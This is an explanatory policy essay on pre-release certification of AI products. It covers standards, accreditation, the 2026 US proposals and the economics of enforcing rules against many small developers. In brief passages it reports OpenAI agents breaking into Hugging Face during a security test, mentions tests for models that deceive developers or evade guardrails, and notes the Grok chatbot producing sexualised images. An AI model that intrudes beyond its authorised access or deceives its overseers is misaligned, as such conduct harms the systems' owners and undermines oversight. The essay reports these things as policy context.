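# Certifying AI products before release, and why it is hard to enforce on many small developers

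## How certification before release works, and who makes AI products

Certification before release is a form of product regulation in which a maker must show that a product meets written requirements before putting it on sale. Governments already require it in some form for medical devices, children's products and radio transmitters, and several 2026 proposals would extend it to artificial intelligence. AI products have an unusual supply chain. One company may train a model, another alter it, another build an app around it and yet another distribute the result, but one person with a rented computer can also do everything after the initial training. The effect of a certification rule therefore depends largely on what the certificate covers and who has to obtain it.

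### From a standard to permission to sell

A standard is a written specification of what a product or process must satisfy, and often of how to test it. The best-known bodies that write standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental organisations in Geneva that work together on information technology. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance standards from design standards using the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge. The primer recommends performance standards where possible because they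 leave more room for invention.

Conformity assessment is any procedure for checking that a product meets a standard or a legal requirement. Someone gathers evidence by testing a sample, inspecting the product or auditing records. Someone then reviews the evidence and, if it is good enough, issues a signed statement that the product conforms. Permission to sell comes from a law that makes this statement a condition of sale, not from the statement itself. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the field, warns that such a statement carries no legal guarantee of its own.

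Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explain in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that EU legislators write the requirements in broad terms, and European standards bodies then turn them into steps that an engineer can follow. A company may ignore the standards and make its own argument that it complies, but if it follows an officially adopted standard, it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it has met the matching part of the law.

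Certification works best when the standard is precise. Pouget and Zuhdi point to the EU's specification for diagnostic tests for diseases such as HIV, which sets the number of experiments, who administers the test, what to measure and the passing score. They doubt that AI standards can soon be as precise. Engineers can check conventional software component by component, but nobody designed the inner workings of a machine-learning model by hand. An assessor therefore has to rely on testing the model's behaviour, and good results in the tested situations may not carry over to new ones. When the European Commission's research centre reviewed eight promising AI standards, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail.

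In July 2026 the European standards bodies published their first standard written to support the EU's AI Act. According to Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, it concerns how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. This is useful for managing a company, but it doesn't give laboratories a pass mark for testing a chatbot.

### Self-declaration, third-party certification and government approval

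The lightest check is self-declaration, in which the maker assesses the product and signs the result, with no outside check before sale. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an outside consultant whom the maker controls still counts as the maker's own. Carnahan and Phelps write that self-declaration generally suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets with suitable penalties for bad products and a working way to remove them. Penalties and removal come after the sale and require an authority that can find the maker, which is a much more serious problem with an anonymous developer than with a washing-machine company.

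Third-party certification is a written finding by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a standard. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for example, requires it for devices with a radio transmitter, and private certifiers approved by the FCC carry it out. Certification costs more than a supplier's own declaration, and the extra confidence it provides depends on the certifier being competent and free of commercial pressure.

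With government approval, a public authority reviews the evidence and makes the decision itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices. There is no separate word for this in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, where a regulator that acts for consumers counts as a representative of the user's side.

Regimes also combine these elements. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent laboratory tests for children's products, and backs this requirement with civil and criminal penalties, checks on imports and a recall system.

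### Certifying a product, an organisation or a person

The certificates that AI companies announce usually cover the company rather than its products. They are based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 that sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the way an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. According to CEPA, holders include Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation that it has a framework for identifying and reducing risks.

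That description is accurate but narrower than a buyer might suppose. An auditor who grants the certificate has found that a process exists and that people follow it. As Bologa notes, the auditor has not found that a given model answers correctly or resists misuse. How well a company is run doesn't determine whether a particular model is good. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes the standard, which deals with organisational practice, from the EU AI Act, which deals with individual systems.

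Certifying a product means examining the product itself, usually one version or type of it. Certifiers can also examine a person's competence, including in work on AI. PECB (2026), a certification company, announced in August 2026 that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited its certificates for people who implement or audit AI management systems.

Certification has no formal size requirement. ISO presents ISO/IEC 42001 as suitable for organisations of every size, and AIQI says it can apply even to a sole trader. But Bologa expects small vendors to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors, while large companies absorb the expense of satisfying both the international and the European standards.

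### Accreditation

Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers and regulators need a way to tell which certifiers know their work. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page says that ISO does no certification itself. A private certifier audits the company, and an accreditation body assesses the certifier. For example, the firm Schellman audited IBM for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering its open-weight Granite models. According to IBM, the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited Schellman in 2024.

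ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what a certifier must be able to do before it audits AI management systems. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025, half a year after Anthropic got its certificate. That November BSI (2025), the British standards and certification organisation, became the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for these audits. Its announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, mentions firms racing to advertise AI audits and the danger of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI has an interest in raising this worry because it sells accredited audits, but the worry is reasonable in a market this young.

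The chain of oversight ends with accreditation bodies. They declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, and their counterparts in other countries review them.

### Control before sale and market surveillance after it

Market surveillance is official checking of products already on sale, with power to order correction or withdrawal. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which covers ordinary goods, authorities check documents and, where appropriate, test samples in a laboratory. They cannot test everything, so they must choose products by risk, based on the hazards of the product type, the firm's record, and consumer complaints or press reports. If a product fails and its maker does not fix the problem, they can order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which aims to get the product back from people who already have it. Authorities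 count a certificate from an accredited body in the maker's favour, but they can still investigate the product.

Certifiers also do some checking after sale. The FCC requires its private certifiers to take samples of the devices they have certified, retest them and report every year. This checks whether certified devices still meet the requirements, but it doesn't cover devices whose makers never applied for certification.

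In market surveillance, officials have to look for products themselves, whereas control before sale relies on makers to come forward. EU law makes the search easier for many physical goods. Toys, machinery and radio equipment, among others, may be sold only if a business established in the Union is responsible for them, and that business's name and postal address must appear on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document. A model file downloaded from a website has no packaging to carry an address and does not pass through customs.

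### The layers of AI production

A developer makes a base model in the first and most expensive stage of AI development, by training a large neural network on a large amount of text, images or other data. The trained model is a set of numbers called parameters or weights. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

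Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original training cost. An application builder then turns the model into a usable product by adding standing instructions, input and output filters, a user interface, and sometimes a link to a database. Anyone who modifies another party's model or builds a product on it is usually called a downstream developer. Finally, a host distributes the result, as Hugging Face does for model files and app stores do for finished applications.

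Suppose a three-person firm downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on several thousand worked school exercises, builds an app around it and sells the app to parents as a homework tutor. The firm is both fine-tuner and application builder, and it is not obvious what anyone could certify.

The base model's developer can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as IBM does, and a laboratory could also test the model for general hazards, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. Parents would learn little about the tutor from either. The laboratory could not have tested how the model explains fractions to a nine-year-old who is close to tears, because nobody had yet decided to use it for tutoring.

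Fine-tuning then changes the weights, and the laboratory's results describe the old ones. EU product law addresses this situation with the concept of "substantial modification". Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) describes a three-point test in the European Commission's guidance. The first point is whether a change has altered the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen. A product that meets the test counts as new and may need a fresh assessment. Turning a general chat model into a children's tutor arguably changes its purpose, but the developer arguably foresaw such uses, since it published the weights so that people would adapt them. If the tutor does count as new, the three people are likely to be its manufacturer, because the EU regulation defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes a product, or has it made,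 and markets it under their own name. They would then be responsible for the model even though they never saw its original training.

The finished app is the most natural thing to certify, because it is what the child uses. A standard for homework tutors might set a minimum rate of correct answers, require a safe response when a pupil mentions self-harm, and limit what the firm does with a child's data. The firm could declare that it complies, or pay a certifier to test the app. Carnahan and Phelps warn that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord, and not its heating element, cannot show that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a certificate for the base model alone could not show that the tutor is safe.

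The host doesn't make products, but it could refuse to list a tutor that has no certificate, or remove one already listed. EU law already requires online services to cooperate when an authority asks for help with a specific case involving a risky product sold through them. But the three people could still sell the tutor from their own website.

### What an update does to the certificate

Suppose the tutor passes its test in March, and the base model's developer publishes a better version in May. If the firm keeps the old model, its certificate still describes its product, since the copy on its server has not changed. If it moves to the new model, it has to fine-tune again, and the March results describe an app it no longer sells. A firm that rents its model over the internet has less control, because the provider may change the model even if the firm does nothing.

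The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reports that a version of a program goes on the market once, when the maker first offers it, and that later downloads of the same version don't count as new releases. A thousand copies therefore need no more assessment than one. For updates, the test is whether the modification is substantial, which is hard to judge in advance with AI. Redesigning a menu is presumably harmless, but deleting the line in the standing instructions that tells the model to give hints and not answers takes seconds and could change what every pupil gets from the tutor.

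*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws on workshops about standards in banking, workplace safety, medical devices and other fields. It concludes that decisions to retest and re-approve AI systems should depend on the level of risk and take account of how the systems change. It also proposes that the US Department of Defense set thresholds or triggers for how rigorously to test military systems. A defence ministry knows which systems it has bought, but a regulator of AI homework tutors would first need to find out that a tutor exists, and then that it has changed.

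Withdrawing a certificate has a similar problem. The issuing body can revoke it, and a host can delete the file, but neither step removes copies people have already downloaded.

In a hypothetical but plausible case, ten developers each release four versions a year, and each version takes thirty working days to assess. This would keep five or six assessors busy. With a hundred thousand developers on the same schedule, it would take about 55,000. Lighter checks, exemptions for low-risk products and automated tests would all reduce that number, but each would mean less scrutiny than the ten developers receive. It is unclear whether a rule that works for ten developers could be adapted to a hundred thousand, many of them small, abroad or unknown to the authorities, and how much protection it would still provide.

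## Proposals for an AI standards body and for certification before release

Most of the proposals published in 2026 would not apply to those hundred thousand developers. They cover the companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and exempt nearly everyone else. The exemption usually relies on a size threshold, which is a level of compute, revenue, spending or staff below which a rule does not apply. Earlier proposals would have covered far more developers.

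### From algorithms in general to a few developers

In 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Uncertified systems would remain legal, but their makers would face stricter liability. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove that its makers had been negligent. The makers of an uncertified system would owe damages however careful they had been, and the victim could collect the whole sum from any company in the supply chain. The three-person firm with the homework tutor could launch without certification, but if the app harmed a child, the damages could bankrupt the firm.

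Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) went further. It proposed an agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs. For less worrying algorithms, the agency would only write standards or require disclosure. Its requirements would depend on how dangerous and how hard to predict the algorithm was, so a dangerous product from a tiny firm would need approval just like one from a large company.

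By 2023 the discussion had shifted to focus on a handful of developers. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. He also asked the senators not to burden startups and open-source projects. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that included an independent licensing body.

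California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, revived Scherer's bargain but replaced the agency with private certifiers. The state's attorney general would approve the certifiers, and a developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give even small developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, because the legal protection would be the same whichever certifier they used.

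### Voluntary government testing: the June 2026 executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, is the first of the 2026 measures and the only one here that took effect. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers can let the government examine their models early.

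Developers do not have to submit anything. A developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and according to the accounting firm EY, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. The tests concern only advanced cyber capabilities. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must develop a classified process for benchmarking these capabilities, which also determines which models count as covered.

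The best-known number in the executive order, 30 days, is a maximum. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers may provide access to a model for *up to* 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", so a developer who provides access for four days is still within the framework. The order attaches no penalty to a bad result. It also expressly rules out using the framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement", as quoted in Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*.

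An earlier draft of the order was broader. Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the change reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. EY thinks compulsory preclearance would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government sets conditions for its own purchases.

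Small developers can ignore the order without penalty, and so can large laboratories such as OpenAI. The order works only as long as the large laboratories see some advantage in cooperating, such as learning the results of the government's classified tests of their models.

### Independent evaluators: Anthropic's framework

In the same month Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations written mainly for the US federal government. It would make testing compulsory for developers that pass both a cut-off for training compute and a cut-off for either AI revenue or research spending. This would exempt a rich company that trains only small models, as well as a company that trains a large model but falls below both financial cut-offs.

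The tests cover biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of these. The developer runs them first and publishes a summary. It must also regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, who gets the unredacted version of the developer's risk report, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator then publishes a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims. The developer must issue a risk report every six months and document each new model when releasing it, but it doesn't need the evaluator's approval to release a model.

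Anthropic writes that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the deployment of very dangerous models, but it offers policymakers options without settling on one. In the main option, a government agency could act if required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to models already in use.

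To prevent abuse of this power, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court for each remedy and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of risk. As a side effect, the second safeguard would make the evaluator's opinion decisive, so it would matter greatly who picks the evaluator. If the developer and its evaluator both concluded that a model was acceptable, an agency that disagreed could only challenge the evaluator's qualifications, independence or access.

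Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies may seek out the evaluators who ask the least of them and grade most generously. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that they could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment seems much the better idea, because evaluators would not need to please developers to get work. Under ratings alone, a developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator with a passable score. But random assignment requires a reasonable number of qualified evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

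Unlike Scherer's proposal and SB 813, the framework also would not reward compliance with immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. This protects victims, but it removes an incentive that might lead small developers to join a voluntary scheme. The framework doesn't need that incentive because it is mandatory for large developers and doesn't cover small ones.

### Tiers of duties: the FRONTIER Act

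Six members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill on July 23 that would turn similar ideas into law. The sponsors present it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office. A June draft of that package already included licensed "independent verification organizations". According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they would audit large frontier developers twice a year and be licensed by the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The July bill would have a new under secretary of commerce issue the licences, and would use the licensed verifiers only for the very largest developers.

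The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers, each carrying the duties of the tiers below it. Anyone who trains a model above the compute cut-off must publish a transparency report before or when deploying it, and must report serious safety incidents. The transparency report is a self-declaration, but it must describe the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments.

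Large developers must also write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, register with the government, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with their own framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks much the same thing and has the same weakness, which is that a company can comply fully with an inadequate framework. The bill deals with this by setting minimum requirements for the frameworks and, in the top tier, by having a licensed verifier continuously assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier has access to unredacted records at any time.

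Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A laboratory can test whether a water pipe holds a given pressure, but no test exists for whether the benefits of a general-purpose model exceed a small chance of a disaster. Two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite answers. They might not even run the same tests, because the bill has each applicant for a licence propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the under secretary must then find adequate.

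The rules on losing a licence are more promising. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the deficiency and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Verifiers can therefore protect themselves by reporting deficiencies in writing. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier might work for years before being exposed.

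The bill, like Anthropic's framework, does not require certification before release. Trahan's office describes no requirement that developers wait for a favourable assessment before releasing a model. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the secretary of commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. Developers who violate an order face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

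The text affects small developers in two places. One is its definition of a frontier model, which counts the compute of the original training run together with any later fine-tuning by a developer. Read literally, this might make a firm that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model a frontier developer, because the original run is already above the cut-off. The drafters more likely wanted to stop a large developer from splitting its training into pieces. The wording allows both readings, and under the literal one our tutoring firm would have to publish a report on catastrophic risk.

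Under the bill, the under secretary may raise the cut-offs but may not lower them. The drafters presumably wanted to keep the law from applying to smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. But Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and for that reason recommends considering a threshold based on capabilities. If Anthropic is right, officials would need the power to lower the cut-offs, which the bill does not give them.

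The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its targets include laws in California, New York and Illinois. State rules for AI users and state laws protecting children would remain in force. In its framework, Anthropic opposes such preemption unless the federal regime is at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals. This bill arguably falls short of that because it includes no general power to block an unsafe release.

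As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two committees. On September 17, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The most direct proposal for certification before release came in July from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by a government agency, that makes and enforces rules for its members. Hassabis's version would get most of its money from AI companies, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of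 open-source developers.

The body would use a set of benchmarks to decide which models to examine. Models that scored above certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class", regardless of their origin or whether their weights were open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, the models would have to pass it to be deployed in the US market. The assessment would cover cyber and biological threats and other high-risk domains, and could include tests for deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails. Models below the frontier, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

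A benchmark measures something closer to danger than a compute cut-off does, but it is harder to apply in practice. A developer knows before training whether a compute rule applies, because it knows roughly how much compute it is about to buy, but nobody knows a model's benchmark score until somebody has tested the finished model. Testing the models of five famous laboratories is trivial, but to find an unexpected frontier model from an obscure developer, the standards body would have to test a great many models that turn out to be exempt.

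Barring a model from the US market would also hurt a company that sells subscriptions to American businesses much more than it would hurt a foreign group that posts free weights on its own website. Americans can download those weights without anyone having "deployed" the model in the United States in the ordinary sense.

Hassabis hoped that the American body would be a starting point for shared international standards. Speaking before the UN Security Council in September, Altman called for national and international standards for frontier AI. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. Countries could agree on a standard without agreeing on who enforces it. The IEC's electrical standards are international, for instance, but each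 country decides whether to keep non-compliant kettles out of its shops.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

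The companies had first wanted federal supervision. Stan writes that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li adds, in a Chinese-language account of the same reporting (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

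The planned authority would support third-party testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how laboratories should keep their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. In September, the planners were still discussing whether it would also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but according to Li, some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The membership rules were also undecided. Li reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

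The companies had not set out any enforcement powers for dealing with a model that fails. FINRA, by contrast, is backed by federal law, so a broker who defies it can lose the right to do business. If OpenAI ignored a finding of the new authority, the authority could presumably expel it, but OpenAI could go on selling its models. The plan might still be useful, since common rules for incident reports and auditors would save a later regulator a lot of work. But for now the authority would be a voluntary body that gives good technical advice, and the threat of expulsion would have no effect on developers who never joined.

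### Do these rules protect the companies that propose them?

Three of the largest AI companies are designing rules for the industry, and Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In the post that The Straits Times quotes, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Some people in the industry raised similar concerns with the reporters behind Li's account. They said that the authority could become a barrier to entry, and that developers of open models in particular might struggle to get a say in its standards.

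This is the old charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The mechanism is plausible, because testing a model and keeping an auditor informed involve large fixed costs that a company with billions in revenue can easily absorb and a company with thirty employees may not survive. Large companies can therefore gain from a rule that costs them money if it hurts their rivals more. The opponents also have interests at stake, since Meta would eventually face the rules and Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use for training.

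Supporters reply that small developers are exempt. Hassabis explicitly exempts them, and Anthropic's double condition excludes any developer without very large revenue or spending. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses only on a "handful of companies". If the exemptions hold, the compliance costs fall almost entirely on the incumbents, which weakens the charge that the rules would create a cartel.

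I think this is a good answer to the complaint about costs for startups, and a poor one to Gomez.

An exemption would spare a mid-sized company like Cohere the cost of the tests for a few years, but it would give the company no say in the rules. If the company succeeds, the rules will eventually apply to it, and by then its competitors will have decided what counts as a frontier model and who may audit one. The open-source representatives on Hassabis's proposed board would help somewhat, depending on how many votes they had.

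Exempt companies may also need the certificate to do business, even if no law requires it. Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, and buyers in banks or hospitals may start asking for it. A government could do the same through its purchasing rules, which EY singles out as the exception to the need for legislation.

The exemption also leaves the public exposed to unchecked products from small developers. None of the 2026 proposals would lead anyone to test the homework tutor. Even if OpenAI had built it, the required tests would concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A tutor that gives terrible advice to a suicidal twelve-year-old falls far below that threshold.

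Supporters can fairly say that they never meant to certify homework tutors, and that other laws cover ordinary products. This is roughly the British government's position. In the Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister pointed to existing regulation of AI "at the point of use", new powers over chatbots, and the AI Security Institute's voluntary testing of models before release. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds answered that the institute's analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. In the Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a speaker asked whether ministers would also regulate AI during development and make testing before deployment mandatory. Dodds's example is a strong argument against relying on the present voluntary tests, but making the same tests compulsory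 would not have helped unless they had also covered sexualised images.

The exemption is harder to defend for the catastrophic risks themselves, because the frontier moves. Suppose that in 2027 a model counts as frontier-class, and needs a review, if it scores 70 on some biology benchmark. By 2029 the large laboratories' models score 95, and the standards body has raised the threshold to 90. A ten-person firm now releases a model that scores 75. The model is exempt, although it would have needed a review two years earlier and would be just as helpful to someone growing a pathogen. Society may have better defences by then, and the body could choose to keep the old threshold for biology. But a threshold that tracks the best models will keep exempting older capabilities from review just as small developers become able to afford them.

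The gap is more serious for open-weight models because releasing weights is irreversible. The FRONTIER Act takes some account of this by including the release of a model's weights among its examples of a "substantial modification", which can trigger a new transparency report. But neither an emergency order nor Anthropic's option of restricting models already in use could affect copies people had downloaded. A regulator can therefore prevent an open-weight model from spreading only before its release, which is a good reason to make pre-release review stricter for open models than for closed ones. Unfortunately, the planned industry authority would probably start without many of the developers who publish weights.

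### Independence, access and measurement

Even for the few developers the proposals cover, the value of a review depends on who does it. In most of these designs, AI companies fund the reviewers. Hassabis defends industry funding as the way to attract first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale testing, which is reasonable given what those researchers could earn at an AI laboratory. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither a large developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer can still pay the auditor for its work. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the licensed verifiers remain independent of the industry.

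Anthropic goes further on this point and suggests a common industry fund and a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at the companies they reviewed. With a common fund, an evaluator's income would no longer depend on satisfying one developer. The industry would still have collective influence, because companies that dislike strict evaluations in general could press for a smaller fund. The planned Standards Authority is in the most difficult position, because its founders would be among the first companies assessed and it would also set the qualifications for their auditors. Stan notes that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI the week before. Li reports that one person with experience of the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by the same three companies and Microsoft, doubted that such bodies really solve the problem. The person remarked that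 companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

Thorough evaluation can conflict with security. To find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, an evaluator may need a version with its safeguards removed, which criminals would also want to steal. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators to protect such access with security in proportion to the danger. This is sensible, but it makes evaluation expensive and favours large evaluators, and random assignment achieves little when there are few evaluators. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards, so an evaluator needs no permission, although records of how the developer trained and tested the model may still be unavailable.

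A 30-day ceiling on evaluation suits laboratories that want to release quickly, but it may be too short for some tests. Automated benchmarks might take a weekend, while finding out whether a model deceives its developers, or whether a determined group of biologists could get real help from it, could take much longer. Anthropic's framework treats an evaluation with too little time or access as a violation that the agency can act on, but neither the executive order nor Hassabis's initial voluntary phase sets a minimum evaluation time.

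Review before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, before certification would have come up. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act partly address this by extending risk reporting to models that developers use internally.

If developers know the test questions in advance, they can train a model to answer them without making it any safer. Hassabis therefore proposes that the standards body eventually write "held-out" tests, which the laboratories never see, and replace outdated ones perhaps every quarter. The classified benchmarks under the executive order have the same advantage. But a maker can check its own product against a published standard before paying for an official test, which it cannot do if the test is secret. A large laboratory can cope, because it talks to the testers regularly and can afford to fail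 and try again. If a government extended such tests to small firms, many would learn whether they could sell their product only after they had paid to build it.

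## Economic and legal theory of enforcement against many small producers

A small firm that doubts it would pass an official test, or cannot pay for one, can release its product without telling the regulator. Whether this is worth the risk depends on the firm's chance of getting caught, which falls as the number of firms grows, and on what the firm has to lose, which may be very little.

### When breaking a rule pays

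The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts. The argument also covers companies, and Becker applied it to antitrust law.

Suppose that an offence brings in an income of Y, that the chance of conviction is p, and that the fine is F. The expected utility of the offence is pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U measures how much the offender values a given income. For a developer who skips certification, the income from the offence is the compliance cost it saves, c. If the developer cares only about the average result, its expected gain is c − p × F. It therefore does better by complying when

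p × F > c.

A regulator can make up for rare checks with large fines, since a 1% chance of losing €10 million has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of losing €1 million. Inspectors are expensive, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. In Becker's model, the cheapest policy is therefore a very large fine that the state rarely imposes.

Compliance also depends partly on attitudes to risk. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Cautious people respond more to a larger fine than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction. A cautious founder might therefore comply even when breaking the rule has the better average result, and one who likes risk might break the rule even when complying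 is better on average.

Rare checks and huge fines would suit a regulator with a hundred thousand developers to watch, but only if those developers could pay the fines.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a regulator can make 2,000 assessments a year, and compliance costs each developer €30,000 a year. With ten developers, the regulator can assess them all, so the probability of assessment, p, is 100%, and any fine above €30,000 is enough to deter violations. With 100,000 developers and random checks, p is 2%, and the fine must exceed €30,000 ÷ 0.02, or €1.5 million.

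Now suppose that the three-person firm with the homework tutor would lose €200,000 if it went bankrupt. A fine of €1.5 million would then hurt it no more than a fine of €200,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this limit for people who cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, because either one takes everything. Lawyers call such a person "judgment proof". If A stands for the firm's assets, the condition for compliance becomes

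p × (the smaller of F and A) > c.

At a 2% chance of detection, the tutoring firm expects to lose €4,000 a year by ignoring the rule and saves €30,000. Raising the fine to €50 million would not change this, because the firm has only €200,000 to lose. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 15% (€30,000 ÷ €200,000), which means 15,000 assessments a year. If each took thirty working days, as in the earlier example about updates, the regulator would need about 2,000 assessors instead of about 270. Even checking every firm every year would not deter one with less than €30,000 to lose.

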